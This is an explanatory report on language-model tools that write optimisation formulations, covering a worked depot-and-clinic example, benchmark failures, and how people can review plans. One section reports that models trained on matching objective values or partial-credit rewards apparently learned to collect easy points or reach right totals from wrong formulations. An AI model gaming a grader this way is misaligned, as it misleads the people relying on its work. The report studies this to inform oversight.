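# Human oversight of automated optimisation models in high-stakes decisions

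## How optimisation models are built and where automated tools enter

An optimisation model is a mathematical description of a decision problem. It consists of the quantities someone can choose, the rules those choices must follow, and a measure of how good each choice is. Hospitals use such models to draw up rosters, carriers to plan routes, and public agencies to share out scarce places and supplies. Building one has usually required a specialist in operations research, the branch of applied mathematics that deals with such decisions. Xiao, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Optimization Modeling Meets LLMs*, cite a poll of users of Gurobi, a commercial optimisation package, in which 81% of respondents held advanced degrees and nearly half had specialised in operations research.

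Large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now do part of the specialist's work. A planner describes the problem in ordinary words, and the tool writes the model and the code that solves it. Someone still has to judge whether the model describes the real decision and whether to act on its results. This is harder because developers aim these tools at people with no training in the mathematics.

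### A small model: two depots and three clinics

Two depots, North and South, supply three clinics. The table gives the cost of sending one unit along each route, the stock at each depot and the exact number of units each clinic needs.

| | Clinic A | Clinic B | Clinic C | Stock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 4 | 6 | 9 | 60 |
| South | 5 | 3 | 8 | 50 |
| Units needed | 40 | 30 | 30 | |

Clinic C must also get at least 10 units from each depot, so that it never depends on only one.

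The **decision variables** are the quantities the planner controls, here the six shipments. Write nA for the units North sends to A, sA for the units South sends to A, and so on. The **constraints** are the rules, and the **objective** is the total cost, which the planner wants as low as possible. Together they make up the **formulation**:

```
minimise    4nA + 6nB + 9nC + 5sA + 3sB + 8sC

subject to  nA + nB + nC ≤ 60      (North's stock)
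            sA + sB + sC ≤ 50      (South's stock)
            nA + sA = 40           (need at A)
            nB + sB = 30           (need at B)
            nC + sC = 30           (need at C)
            nC ≥ 10,  sC ≥ 10      (C draws on both depots)
            all six variables ≥ 0
```

The depots hold 110 units and the clinics take exactly 100, so the stock lines use "≤" and the clinic lines use "=". If the stock lines also used "=", the depots would have to ship all 110 units, and no plan could satisfy the model.

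A solution is **feasible** if it satisfies every constraint. North could send 40 units to A and 20 to C while South sends 30 to B and 10 to C. That works, and it costs 160 + 180 + 90 + 80 = 510. An **optimal** solution is a feasible one that no other feasible solution beats, and in a problem this small one can find it by hand. A's cheapest source is North, so its 40 units cost at least 160. B's cheapest source is South, so its 30 units cost at least 90. C must take 10 units from North, for 90, and can do no better than take the other 20 from South, for 160. No plan can therefore cost less than 160 + 90 + 90 + 160 = 500. The stocks happen to allow exactly this plan, since North ships 50 of its 60 units and South ships all 50:

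- North sends 40 units to A and 10 to C.
- South sends 30 units to B and 20 to C.

Any other feasible plan moves some units to a dearer route, so this is the only one that costs 500.

Real models can have thousands of variables, and software called a **solver** finds the best solution to the model it is given. The solver cannot check whether that model is right. If someone enters a cost of 8 as 3, it will optimise using the 3. The **plan** is the decision recommended by the solved model, here the four shipments.

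The formulation above would let a depot send 12.5 units. If units cannot be divided, the modeller declares the variables to be **integers**. This changes nothing in the example, because the best plan already uses whole units. But if supplies came only in sealed crates of 20, no number of crates would add up to B's 30 units, and no feasible plan would exist. Integer variables can also express yes-or-no choices. Xiao and colleagues give a power-station model in which a variable u equals 1 when a generating unit is on and 0 when it is off. The constraint Pmin·u ≤ x ≤ Pmax·u forces the output x to zero when the unit is off and keeps it between the unit's limits when it is on.

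Integer variables make optimisation problems harder to solve. Xiu, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in *Large Language Models for Operations Research* that the number of feasible solutions to such problems often grows exponentially with their size. Exact methods guarantee the best solution but can take very long on large problems. Heuristic methods find good feasible plans in reasonable time but don't guarantee the best one. Someone who reads "optimal" on a screen should ask which kind of method ran. Even an exact method guarantees the best solution only for the model as written.

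### From a description to a plan

**Automated formulation** is the use of a language model to turn a plain-language description of a problem into a formulation and solver code. *OptiMind* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) presents a Microsoft Research system that does this for a narrowly defined task. The system takes a complete description of the problem, including all its data, and writes a Python program that builds the model, calls a solver and prints the optimal solution.

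For the clinics, the planner would type a paragraph giving the stocks, needs, costs and the rule about C. The tool picks out the elements (six shipments to choose, a cost to minimise, seven limits) and writes a formulation like the one above. It then translates each line into code, so half the rule about C becomes `model.addConstr(nC >= 10)`. The program runs, and the solver returns four shipments and the number 500. *Large Language Models in Operations Research* (2025) divides the process into five steps, starting with understanding the problem and identifying its elements, and treats them as a closed loop.

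The loop matters because it means many tools can correct their own errors. OptiMind receives its latest program, the solver's log and any error messages, and may revise the program over several turns. Zhang and colleagues describe a case in which the printed solution showed more inventory than the store could hold, and the language model corrected a reversed inequality on the next turn. Such repair depends on a visible sign of error in the output. A **silent failure**, where the optimisation model runs and returns a feasible plan but misstates the intended problem, may produce no such sign.

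The clinic data fit in a paragraph, but a regional supplier's would not. Xiao and colleagues separate concrete models, which contain the actual numbers, from abstract models, which use symbols and take their data later. Industry mostly uses abstract models because they can be reused with new data, such as next month's stock figures. Separating the model from its data also allows a **binding error**, in which a correct structure receives wrong numbers or wrongly matched data, such as South's costs in North's row. Liang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Large-Scale Optimization Model Auto-Formulation*, built a tool for problems whose data sit in separate files. One language-model agent classifies the problem, another writes a step-by-step workflow from reference problems of that type, and a third follows the workflow, pulls the relevant records with data-handling tools and writes the formulation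 and code.

*LLMs Can Design Near-Optimal OR Algorithms* (2026) sorts the research by whether the language model writes the formulation, supplies inputs to it, designs the solution method or makes the decision itself. The first arrangement has an advantage for oversight because a reviewer can read the formulation line by line before anyone solves it, whereas a decision made directly by a language model leaves nothing comparable to inspect.

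### How developers make these tools

The simplest approach is prompting, which leaves the language model unchanged and relies on the instructions it is given. An early prompt template from NL4Opt, the competition that produced the field's first benchmark, contained the problem description, the task and the required output format. Later systems such as OptiMUS and Chain-of-Experts assign separate roles to several prompted agents, with one writing the formulation and another the code. Prompting takes few resources and adapts easily to new kinds of problem. However, *Solver-Informed RL* (Chen, Xia and colleagues, 2025) points out that the results depend heavily on the wording of the prompt and on the underlying language model.

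Fine-tuning continues the training of an existing language model on worked examples. Zhang and colleagues note that optimisation has no ready-made collection of examples comparable to the public code on GitHub, so developers create their own. Some have a language model change the constraints or setting of an existing problem and then write the matching formulation, which is more likely to be wrong when the new problem is harder. Others start with an optimisation model they know is solvable and generate a problem description to fit it.

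Fine-tuning on bad examples can make a model less accurate. Zhang and colleagues regenerated the answers to 2,700 synthetic training problems with a stronger language model, taking the majority answer from 64 attempts at each, and 602 of the answers differed from the originals. On a set of cleaned tests, their base model scored 68.2% before fine-tuning, 57.9% after fine-tuning on the original data, and 81.7% after fine-tuning on the cleaned data.

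Reinforcement learning replaces the worked example with a score. The tool attempts a problem, a program grades the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. In Chen and colleagues' system the grade has parts for following the required format, for code that runs, and for reaching the known best objective value. A later stage adds a bonus for advanced modelling techniques, but only if the answer is correct. Zhang and colleagues count an answer ẑ as correct when it differs from the true optimum z* by almost nothing:

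|ẑ − z*| / (|z*| + 1) ≤ 0.000001

They average this over three turns, so the tool gains by being right early and loses by spoiling a right answer.

For the clinics, z* is 500. A formulation that omitted North's stock limit would also give 500, because the best plan leaves 10 units in North's store anyway. It would earn full marks for accuracy, since neither grading scheme compares the constraints with the description. To see how often a matching value comes from a faulty model, Zhang and colleagues had experts audit 30 randomly chosen outputs whose values matched, and all 30 formulations were correct. That is reassuring for benchmark problems, but finding no faults in a sample of 30 is still compatible with a fault rate of nearly one in ten.

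A tool's **training distribution** is the range of problem types, sizes and wordings it learned from. Developers can often describe it concretely. OptiMind's training set has about 4,500 problems, and its developers sort problems into 53 classes and include at most 100 from each. Chen and colleagues generate new problems that are structurally similar to their seed problems, then discard those that an existing language model solves in eight out of ten attempts. Liang and colleagues call a model small if it has fewer than 20 variables and large if it has 100 or more, and observe that earlier fine-tuning work mostly used small ones. A tool that relies on prompting inherits the training distribution of its underlying language model, and its reference examples bias it further towards certain problem types. Liang and colleagues' library has 96 examples, including 24 on resource allocation and 7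 on transportation.

The clinic problem is small, with six variables, and is mostly a textbook transportation problem with an added rule about C. An agency with 40 depots, refrigerated vans and its own jargon would have a problem that differs from familiar ones in type, size and wording.

### Where a person can act

A person can step in at the problem statement, the formulation, the plan or its execution, and each point suits different errors.

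Automated formulation assumes that the description closely matches the model the user has in mind. *Let's Have a Conversation* (2026) argues that when the description is ambiguous or incomplete, the usual tools have no way to find out what the decision-maker wants. If the planner writes that C should draw "on both depots" but leaves out the figure of 10, the tool has to supply a figure itself, and one unit from North would fit the wording. Only someone who knows the purpose of the rule can decide what the figure should be.

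When reviewing the formulation, a reviewer compares the mathematics with the intention. *Large Language Model-Assisted Planning of Electric Vehicle Charging Infrastructure* (2025) describes a workflow in which the language model writes a draft and human experts check and modify it over several exchanges. Once there is a plan, the reviewer sees the recommended shipments and may **override** them (change or reject them) based on local knowledge, for instance that the road from South to C has flooded. During execution, a dispatcher can still stop or reroute a van.

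Developers have automated some of this checking. Xiu and colleagues group the methods into feedback from solvers, self-reflection by the language model, and agents that examine one another's work. These methods have no information about the flood. **Validation** here means checking that the model and its plan fit the real decision, which requires more than confirming that the code runs. *Large Language Models for Combinatorial Optimization* (2025), a systematic review, found that validation often needs substantial input from people who know the domain.

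### Approval before action and supervision during it

With a **human in the loop**, a plan takes effect only after a person approves it. With a **human on the loop**, plans take effect by default while a person watches, ready to intervene. Baum and Laux, in *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026), treat this as a difference in causal structure. The process yields no output without the person in the loop, whereas the person on the loop stands outside the normal chain but can prevent, modify or override its output. On-the-loop supervision need not be continuous. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) studied an arrangement in which people reviewed the system periodically, so any correction came late. Late correction may be fine for a weekly delivery plan, but it is less so once a van has left with the wrong load.

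*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) adds a person over the loop, who sets objectives and reviews aggregate performance. This scales well, but the reviewer notices harm to individuals late, so the book recommends combining the arrangements according to the stakes. For example, the clinics' routine deliveries might go out under monitoring, while any plan that changes C's supply waits for a signature. Definitions of these terms vary, however. *Human Agency and Oversight* defines the human in the loop as the ability to intervene in every decision cycle, which is weaker than required approval. A policy that demands "a human in the loop" should therefore state whether the plan must wait for approval.

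Requiring a person to approve a model's outputs does not guarantee meaningful oversight. Baum and Laux argue that a person who rubber-stamps outputs provides none, and that a monitor with real capacity to intervene may do better. The European Data Protection Supervisor's briefing *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) uses the term "quasi-automation" for human decisions made under the influence of a system's recommendations. It adopts four conditions for effective oversight: the person needs a means to intervene, the relevant information, the authority to override, and intentions that fit the role. With optimisation models, the information condition can easily go unmet. For example, a reviewer who sees only four shipments and the words "optimal, cost 500" cannot tell which constraints the solver applied.

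Reviewers should also report problems that could affect more than the plan they are checking. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) describes oversight as monitoring, deciding and intervening, and says operators can refer problems to people who can change the system. A dispatcher who overrides the same route three weeks in a row has probably found a fault in the model, and whoever maintains it needs to know.

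### What makes a use high-stakes

The mathematics does not determine whether a model needs human review. The clinic model would work equally well for printer paper, with the same variables and the same optimal cost, but hardly anyone would ask for a review in that case.

US federal guidance offers a workable test, which the law firm Wiley sets out in *Trump Administration Revamps Guidance on Federal Use and Procurement of AI*. AI is "high-impact" when its output is a principal basis for decisions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on certain interests, including civil rights, access to housing, employment and government services, human health and safety, and critical infrastructure. The Office of Personnel Management, the federal human resources agency, explains in *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* that human oversight does not by itself take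 a use out of this category. In its view, the output generally stops being the principal basis when an official independently reviews the supporting data, evaluates the logic and then adopts the result. By that reasoning, a supply manager who only signs the list of shipments has not made the clinic decision, but one who also checks the stock figures and reads the constraints has made it.

The effect of a decision is a better guide to how much care a model needs than who approved it, since a missed delivery does the same harm either way. EDPS (2026), in its checklist on human intervention, likewise ties the rigour of oversight to the risk for individuals and society, and allows lighter oversight where the risk is low. It also seems sensible to consider how soon someone would notice an error and whether anyone could undo it. For example, a clinic that runs out of bandages can wait a day for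 more, but it may not be able to wait that long for insulin.

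## Why automated formulation fails on unfamiliar problems

A wrong formulation often gives no sign that it is wrong. *ReLoop* (Lian, Sun and colleagues, 2026) defines a silent failure as one where the code runs without error and the solver returns a feasible solution, but the optimisation model does not capture every constraint and objective term in the description. Such a failure produces no error message that a tool could use to repair its code. Pure coding errors make up only 21–31% of failures, according to *Large Language Models as Optimizers*, a survey of the field by Peran, Hobor and colleagues (2026).

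The clinic problem shows how such an error can go unnoticed. Suppose the tool leaves out the rule that C must draw on both depots. South has 50 units and B takes 30 of them, so C receives the remaining 20 from South and 10 from North anyway. The plan is correct and costs 500. Next month South's stock rises to 60. In the faulty model's plan, all 30 of C's units now come from South and the cost is 490, while the correct model still gives 500. Someone looking only at the costs would think the plan had improved.

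Errors like this become more likely the less a problem resembles those a tool handles well. The best-measured cause is the amount of data.

### More numbers to copy

*Models Can Model, But Can't Bind* (Gao, Ge and colleagues, 2026) splits the tool's job into modelling and binding. Modelling means choosing the variables, the objective and the form of each constraint, and binding means putting each number from the description in its proper place. For the clinics, deciding that nC + sC must equal a fixed total is modelling, and setting that total to 30 is binding. A transportation problem needs the same modelling whether it has 5 depots or 500, but every extra depot adds more numbers and so more chances of a binding error.

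The benchmark Text2Opt-Bench covers 12 categories of problem, some with more than 1,000 variables. A program generates the data and solves the problem before a language model writes the description, so there is a correct answer to check against. An attempt passes if its code runs, the solver reports an optimum, and the objective value falls within 0.01% of the reference value.

To isolate the effect of data size, Gao and colleagues kept the formulation the same and enlarged the tables. The small problems averaged between 1,400 and 5,400 tokens (short pieces of text, often part of a word or number), and the large ones between 23,000 and 35,000. They tested OpenAI's GPT-5 and its smaller, cheaper sibling GPT-5-Nano on 50 problems of each type and size. The figures are the percentages of problems solved correctly.

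| Problem type | GPT-5, small | GPT-5, large | GPT-5-Nano, small | GPT-5-Nano, large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transportation | 100 | 90 | 100 | 32 |
| Transportation with two objectives | 70 | 48 | 60 | 0 |
| Queueing and staffing | 80 | 66 | 56 | 0 |
| Average | 83 | 68 | 72 | 11 |

The transportation row is the clearest evidence. Both language models solved every small problem, so they could produce the correct formulation, but GPT-5-Nano failed on two-thirds of the large ones.

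Much of the fall occurs because larger problems contain more numbers to copy. If a tool copies each number correctly with probability p, and its errors are independent, it copies all k numbers correctly with probability pᵏ. At 99.9% accuracy per number, the tool copies all 12 numbers in the clinic problem correctly 98.8% of the time. A problem with 25 depots and 25 clinics has 625 costs, 25 stocks and 25 needs, and the same tool copies all 675 correctly only about half the time.

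Gao and colleagues found a similar pattern outside optimisation. They hid labelled values in long essays and asked language models from Alibaba's Qwen family to retrieve them. As the text grew, the models gradually got worse at retrieving a single value, but their success rate at retrieving several at once fell from above 90% to zero between 8,000 and 16,000 tokens. The sudden drop, unlike the gradual decline, may be partly due to the test's 128-token limit on answers. For the longer texts, the models had to return eight identifiers of 36 characters each, which probably don't fit within that limit.

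A binding error may change the optimal value very little. In one problem with 12 variables and 13 constraints, GPT-5's only error was to repeat a coefficient of 3.16 from a safety constraint in a constraint on delivery times, which changed the optimal value from 581.41 to 580.06. On the benchmark's resource-allocation problems, every binding failure by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 gave a value within 5% of the correct one, as did 87% of GPT-5's. A reviewer who checks only whether the total looks plausible will miss nearly all of these errors. The plan may also break a real limit even when its total is almost right.

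On the same resource-allocation problems, binding errors made up 60% to 92% of each language model's failures. These figures are probably somewhat too high, because Gao and colleagues counted any output with the right number of variables and constraints but the wrong value as a binding error. That would include outputs with a reversed inequality or a whole-number variable declared as continuous.

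### Larger problems than the training set contained

The results so far concern general-purpose language models, whose training data outsiders can't inspect. Gao and colleagues also fine-tuned a small Qwen model on resource-allocation problems with 2 to 11 variables, then tested it on problems with up to 20. They compared three versions. The first learned only to extract the numbers, and a model that hadn't been fine-tuned then wrote the code. The second learned to write the whole program from worked examples, and the third learned by reinforcement, based on whether its answer matched the correct one.

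| Training | 2–11 variables | 12–20 variables |
|---|---|---|
| Extraction only | 99.2% | 11.2% |
| Whole program, worked examples | 88.6% | 8.6% |
| Whole program, reinforcement | 76.5% | 6.9% |

A problem with twelve variables is fairly small, only twice the size of the clinic example, but the best version went from failing on one of 132 problems to failing on 103 of 116.

When Gao and colleagues extended the training set to problems with up to 15 variables, accuracy on problems with 12 to 15 variables rose to 80.8%. The sharp drop moved to problems with 16 or more variables, where the tool scored 28.1%. They conclude that the limit comes from what the training covered and that extraction has no fixed limit of its own. This seems right, but it means that a developer has to anticipate how large users' problems will be.

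The sharp drop in accuracy did not occur in transportation or job-shop scheduling (assigning jobs to machines in sequence), where the data came in tables with a fixed layout. Specialist extraction models trained on small cases scored 91.7% and 100% on larger ones. When the researchers rewrote the scheduling data as ordinary sentences, accuracy on the larger cases fell to 60%. A prospective user of a fine-tuned tool therefore needs to know the size of the largest problem in its training set and the format of the data it was given, neither of which can be learned from an average score.

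### Rules that affect one another

Size is only part of the difficulty. A modest problem can defeat a tool if its rules interact.

In *ReLoop*, Lian, Sun and colleagues (2026) built RetailOpt-190 to test this. In each problem, a retailer must decide what to order and when, typically for three to five products over four to eight periods, under 10 to 30 constraints. A short shelf life, for example, reduces usable stock, which tightens storage and pushes orders earlier, where they may conflict with supplier lead times. The researchers wrote 38 reference formulations by hand and gave each five sets of numbers.

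The gap between feasible and correct results was widest for the language model DeepSeek-V3.2 when it was prompted directly for code. It returned a solver-feasible result for 91.1% of the 190 problems but a correct one, meaning an objective value within 0.01% of the reference, for only one problem (0.5%). Under the same conditions, Claude Opus 4.6 was correct more often, with 72.1% feasible and 22.6% correct. Relaxing the tolerance to 1% raised the correct share only to 3.7% for DeepSeek and 26.8% for Claude, so small numerical errors explain little of the gap.

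| Correct, direct prompting | RetailOpt-190 | MAMO-ComplexLP | IndustryOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 22.6% | 70.4% | 66.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.5% | 60.1% | 50.0% |

The same language models did far better on two older benchmarks, even though Lian and colleagues applied a tighter tolerance there. One of these, MAMO-ComplexLP, mostly has short descriptions with independent constraints. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of interaction between constraints, since RetailOpt-190 also differs in length and subject. But the reported mistakes suggest that interaction matters, because each faulty line looks reasonable until it is read alongside another. Language models often reversed the index that tracks remaining shelf life, so that fresh stock expired at once. They also charged overnight storage for units that would be sold or thrown away the same day, which counts part of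 the waste cost twice.

Lian and colleagues' own method makes the language model write out the mathematics before the code, and changes inputs to see whether the objective responds. It raised Claude's share of correct plans to 31.1% and its share of feasible plans to 100%. About two-thirds of the plans were still wrong, even though the code for all of them now ran. The researchers describe most of the remaining failures as different but internally consistent ways of breaking down the problem. Some may be mistakes and others may be defensible readings of the text that differ from the reference, but only the person who set the problem could say which.

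### What the description leaves out

Lian and colleagues judge a formulation against the planner's description of the problem. A formulation can pass that test and still misstate the problem if the planner forgot to include something in the description.

Peran and colleagues rank missing or incorrect constraints as the most common formulation error, especially where a constraint rests on unstated domain knowledge. Xiao and colleagues likewise observe that human experts often have to infer constraints that a description only implies. Their power-station example happens to illustrate how easily this goes wrong. The description requires the selected plants to be able to increase their output in case demand exceeds the forecast. The published formulation expresses this as:

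Σ (Pmax − x) ≥ R

Here Pmax is a unit's maximum output, x is its current output and R is the required reserve. Read literally, the sum includes units that are switched off. If one 100-megawatt unit is running at full power and another is idle, the formula gives 100 megawatts of reserve, although the running unit cannot produce any more. Multiplying Pmax by the on/off variable u would restrict the reserve to running units. An engineer at the plant would probably notice that the formula includes idle units, and would also know whether an idle unit can start fast enough to count as reserve.

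Language models can supply some missing knowledge. Text2Opt-Bench includes problems that require Ohm's law to calculate losses in power lines, or a standard queueing formula to calculate staffing. On the small versions of these problems, GPT-5 scored 98% on power lines and 80% on staffing, while Claude Opus 4.6 scored 88% and 92%. Models can recall these rules because they appear in textbooks, but they have no way to recall that a particular loading dock closes at noon on Fridays.

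Data can be incomplete in the same way. For *NLData2Opt*, Liu, Atarashi and colleagues (2026) took existing benchmark problems, separated the description from the data and made the data messier. Some tables contain irrelevant columns. In other cases the language model has to calculate a figure, such as profit from revenue and expenses, or forecast next period's demand from at least seven past observations. They tested ten language models, including Claude Opus 4.6, and no average score exceeded 0.77.

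The 77% figure measures how close the objective value is to the reference, not the proportion of correct formulations. If the true cost is 500, an answer of 510 scores 0.98, so the share of fully correct formulations could be well below 77%. But the benchmark draws on older collections that contain errors, so some of the shortfall may come from wrong reference answers.

Even this benchmark, like RetailOpt-190, has to give the language model enough information to reach a definite answer, because otherwise nobody could mark the response. Scores on both benchmarks therefore measure performance only on complete requests, and a real planner's request may be incomplete.

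### Structures that tools handle badly

Vehicle routing with delivery windows is a common logistics problem, but strong language models had difficulty with even small instances of it. GPT-5 solved 70% of the Text2Opt-Bench cases of this problem, Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 50% and Claude Opus 4.6 solved 38%. All three scored at least 98% on plain transportation problems.

Automated formulation can fail when a problem needs a constraint that people rarely think to state. Suppose a van must visit clinics A, B and C and return to the depot. Requiring one arrival and one departure at every stop does not guarantee a single route. A solver could satisfy that rule with two separate loops, one between the depot and A and another between B and C, which no van would ever reach. The formulation also needs subtour elimination constraints, which force a single connected route. Gao and colleagues found errors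 in these constraints, and Peran and colleagues list them among the field's recurring mistakes.

However, a low score on a category doesn't always mean that the models struggle with the problem's structure. The three language models scored between 62% and 70% on transportation with uncertain demand, but between 96% and 100% when Gao and colleagues moved the numbers into a separate file. The same change did little to help with routing, where GPT-5 slipped to 66%, Sonnet rose to 62% and Opus fell to 8%.

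This doesn't prove that these structures were rare in training. Routing with delivery windows is a textbook problem and may be harder to formulate. The evidence that an unfamiliar format causes errors is more direct. OptMATH-32B, a language model fine-tuned for optimisation, solved 56.2% of the MAMO-ComplexLP problems in its usual format. When Lian and colleagues asked it to follow their four-stage template, its score dropped to 30.0%. With the template, it failed 65 problems that it had previously solved.

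Specialist training did not help on RetailOpt-190 either. OptMATH-32B and a 32-billion-parameter version of Chen and colleagues' reinforcement-learning system both solved none of the problems at the strict tolerance. An ordinary language model of similar size also scored zero, so the specialist training may not be the cause. Lian and colleagues attribute the result to limited reasoning capacity and report that models of this size tended to reduce the task to a single product or period.

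### The right number from the wrong model

Most benchmarks check only whether a model's objective value matches a reference, and some developers use the same check in training. The clinic model would pass this check even without its rule about C.

*OptArgus* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens. The researchers ran 13 language models on 484 problems, and operations-research experts compared the description, formulation and code in all 6,292 outputs. The resulting labels, intended for testing an automated error detector, fall into four families.

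| Error family | Example | Outputs affected |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | A term has the wrong sign | 92 |
| Variable | A count of whole items becomes a continuous quantity | 1,126 |
| Constraint | "Exactly two" becomes "at most two" | 571 |
| Implementation | The code omits a constraint that the formulation contains | 675 |

About a third of the outputs contained at least one error, and some contained several. The counts depend heavily on which language models were tested, because one very small model, Qwen3-4b, produced 397 of the 675 implementation errors. But errors in the objective were rare for all the models. Tools usually represent what the planner wants to minimise correctly, and make mistakes in what the planner may choose and which rules apply.

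This ordering differs from those of Peran and colleagues, who put constraints first, and Gao and colleagues, who put binding first. The three groups studied different problems and classified errors differently, so reviewers have no single ranking to rely on.

The most important result is that about 12% of the outputs with the correct optimal value, across all 13 language models, were still wrong. ORLM-LLaMA-3-8B, a small language model fine-tuned on worked examples, had the highest error rate. It matched the reference value on 354 problems, and the experts found errors in 110 of those outputs (31.1%). MiniMax-M2.5 had the lowest rate, at 1.0%.

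Training that rewards a matching value could plausibly make this worse. The 7-billion-parameter version of Chen and colleagues' system, which was trained with such a reward, had the highest match rate, at 90.3%, but 20.4% of its matches contained errors. Kimi-K2.5, a general-purpose language model, matched almost as often, at 88.6%, and had errors in only 4.0% of its matches. But ORLM learned by imitation and did worse than either, so the reward can't be the whole explanation, and small size may matter more.

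Rewarding partial progress lowered accuracy in Gao and colleagues' experiments. They gave their fine-tuned language model points for several things, including writing code that ran, reaching an optimum and satisfying the reference constraints. Accuracy fell to 30.2%, from 44.0% under a right-or-wrong reward. They suspect that the language model learned to collect the easier points without getting the whole answer right.

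How strongly a matching optimal value indicates a correct formulation also depends on the test problem. Gao and colleagues compared the resource-allocation outputs that passed with the reference models and found no case in which a genuinely different formulation had reached the same value by chance. Their problems use random decimal coefficients, which make such coincidences unlikely. Li and colleagues took their problems from older benchmarks, where a constraint often has no effect on the optimum. A planner's own data may resemble either set of problems.

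All 30 audited matches from Zhang and colleagues' tool were correct. A tool with Kimi's 4.0% error rate would pass such an audit about three times in ten, and one with ORLM's rate would almost never pass, so their tool's error rate is probably towards the low end of the range.

### What benchmark scores can show

The reference answers are often wrong too. Xiao and colleagues had 11 experts examine seven benchmarks, and at least three confirmed each error. They found errors in at least 26.4% of the problems in NL4Opt and at least 54.0% of those in IndustryOR, which collects cases from industry. The cleanest set, MAMO's EasyLP, had errors in at least 8.1%. Some descriptions contained logical mistakes, such as a quantity with no limit, and some had parameters that made the problem unsolvable. In other cases the answer key was wrong.

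A wrong answer key penalises a correct formulation and rewards one that repeats the mistake, so very high scores are hard to interpret. Peran and colleagues list a best reported result of 97.3% on NL4Opt. A tool could hardly score that high on a set in which a quarter of the problems are faulty, unless its developers used a corrected version or it reproduced the faulty answers.

Xiao and colleagues removed the faulty problems and reran the openly available methods, using GPT-4o for those that rely on prompting. With a standard prompt, GPT-4o solved 61.2% of the cleaned NL4Opt and 38.1% of the cleaned IndustryOR, while ORLM solved 73.8% and 42.9%. Asking GPT-4o to reason step by step did not always help, and on EasyLP it lowered the score from 70.3% to 49.5%. The corrected sets made the comparison between methods fairer, but the researchers did not report the same methods on the old and new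 versions side by side, so their results don't show how much the errors had distorted earlier scores.

Cleaning also left few problems for testing models. At most 46 of IndustryOR's original 100 problems could have survived, so the gap between GPT-4o and ORLM on that set amounts to about two problems. Most of the benchmarks also consist of small problems. NL4Opt averaged 5.6 on Xiao and colleagues' measure of complexity, which counts variables and constraints.

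A large difference on a cleaned benchmark is reasonable evidence that one tool is better than another on that kind of problem. But the scores don't tell a hospital or carrier what failure rate to expect, because its own problems will differ in size and in how completely they are described. Text2Opt-Bench comes closer to industrial scale, with up to 2,600 variables in some staffing problems, but its tables are clean and complete. The fall from 83% to 68% is also a result for only one of the strongest language models, GPT-5, because Gao and colleagues report no large-table results for the Claude models.

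Newer language models make fewer errors on the easy sets. Li and colleagues left GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro out of their panel because the 484 problems would have produced too few errors to study. They expect both models to fail on harder collections such as MIPLIB-NL, which is meant to reach industrial scale, but give no figures. The percentages here will date quickly, so they are more useful to anyone choosing a tool now as a guide to where errors occur than to how often.

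### Repairs, and facts that no tool can supply

Developers can already repair many binding errors. Gao and colleagues' method stores the numbers in a separate file and has the language model write code that loads them, instead of copying them one by one. With perfectly extracted data, a single attempt recovered 12 to 27 percentage points on problem types where binding was the main difficulty. Adding irrelevant text to restore the prompt's original length made no significant difference, so the improvement did not come from shortening the prompt.

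The method lowers scores on some other problems. Averaged over all 11 categories with tabular data, the change for capable language models ranged from a loss of 8.2 points to a gain of 10.0. GPT-5's score on power lines fell from 98% to 40%. When it couldn't see the numbers, GPT-5 tended to insert an unnecessary conversion factor of one million.

The data is also hard to extract perfectly. When GPT-5-Nano had to build the data file itself, its accuracy on 100 problems was 31%, compared with 47% when it worked straight from the description and 78% when it received a perfect file. It left out required fields and recorded "90% confidence" as 90 where the formula needed 0.9. Liu and colleagues also found that scores generally fell when they moved data into separate tables, because language models had trouble matching names in the formulation to entries in the data. The repair should therefore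 work best for an organisation that already keeps its stocks and costs in a well-labelled database. An organisation with this data scattered across emails and spreadsheets would first have to extract it correctly.

Simpler remedies have helped less. Adding explicit warnings to GPT-5-Nano's prompt lowered its resource-allocation score from 49.2% to 45.7%. Extra attempts help only if there is a way to identify the correct one. On a set of disaster-response problems, a search method that evaluated its own candidates found a correct solution 94% of the time but returned one only 64% of the time.

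Better extraction and more training can't recover a fact that the description never contained. Suppose two suppliers write the same description of their depots and clinics. At the first, all 50 units in South's store are available. At the second, 10 of them are reserved for emergencies, which everyone there knows but nobody wrote down. The best plan costs 500 for the first supplier and 510 for the second, which can send only 40 units from South. A tool that returns a single plan for this description will be wrong for one of the suppliers, however capable it is. It could ask whether any stock is reserved, as some newer tools might, but someone at the depot would still have to know the answer.

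## Deciding where a person must review

The supplier that keeps 10 units back for emergencies can avoid a bad plan if someone at the depot checks it before the vans leave. But a specialist's time costs money, and a depot that replans every day can't have one read every formulation. It needs a way to decide which plans a person must approve and which can take effect without review.

### What to ask about each use

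The decision should start with the harm a wrong plan could do and whether anyone could undo it. The estimate of harm should cover the worst plan the model might plausibly produce, because a faulty formulation can look harmless for months. In the clinic example, the missing rule about C made no difference until South's stock rose to 60 units. The estimate should also account for repetition. An error that costs 200 is trivial in a single plan, but repeating it every week for two years costs more than 20,000.

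The need for review depends partly on how familiar the problem is to the tool. *StarOR* (Li, Ding and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that searches through many candidate formulations before choosing one. It solved 92.7% of the problems in NL4Opt, which are mostly small, but only 32.5% of those in OptMATH, a harder collection. The choice of software library can also matter. *PEARL* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested the 7-billion-parameter version of Chen and colleagues' reinforcement-learning system on MAMO-ComplexLP. The system solved 79% of the problems when it wrote code for Gurobi, its native package, and 3% when it had to use another library, Pyomo. A hospital that switches libraries may therefore have a much less reliable tool, even if its planners enter the same descriptions.

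The time available before a plan takes effect limits what a reviewer can do. StarOR averaged 205 seconds on the OptMATH problems, and a careful human check could easily take longer. A dispatcher who has five minutes to reroute vans around a flooded road will probably approve the plan without checking it properly. It would be better to have someone review the formulation in advance and change only the data on the day, such as which roads are open.

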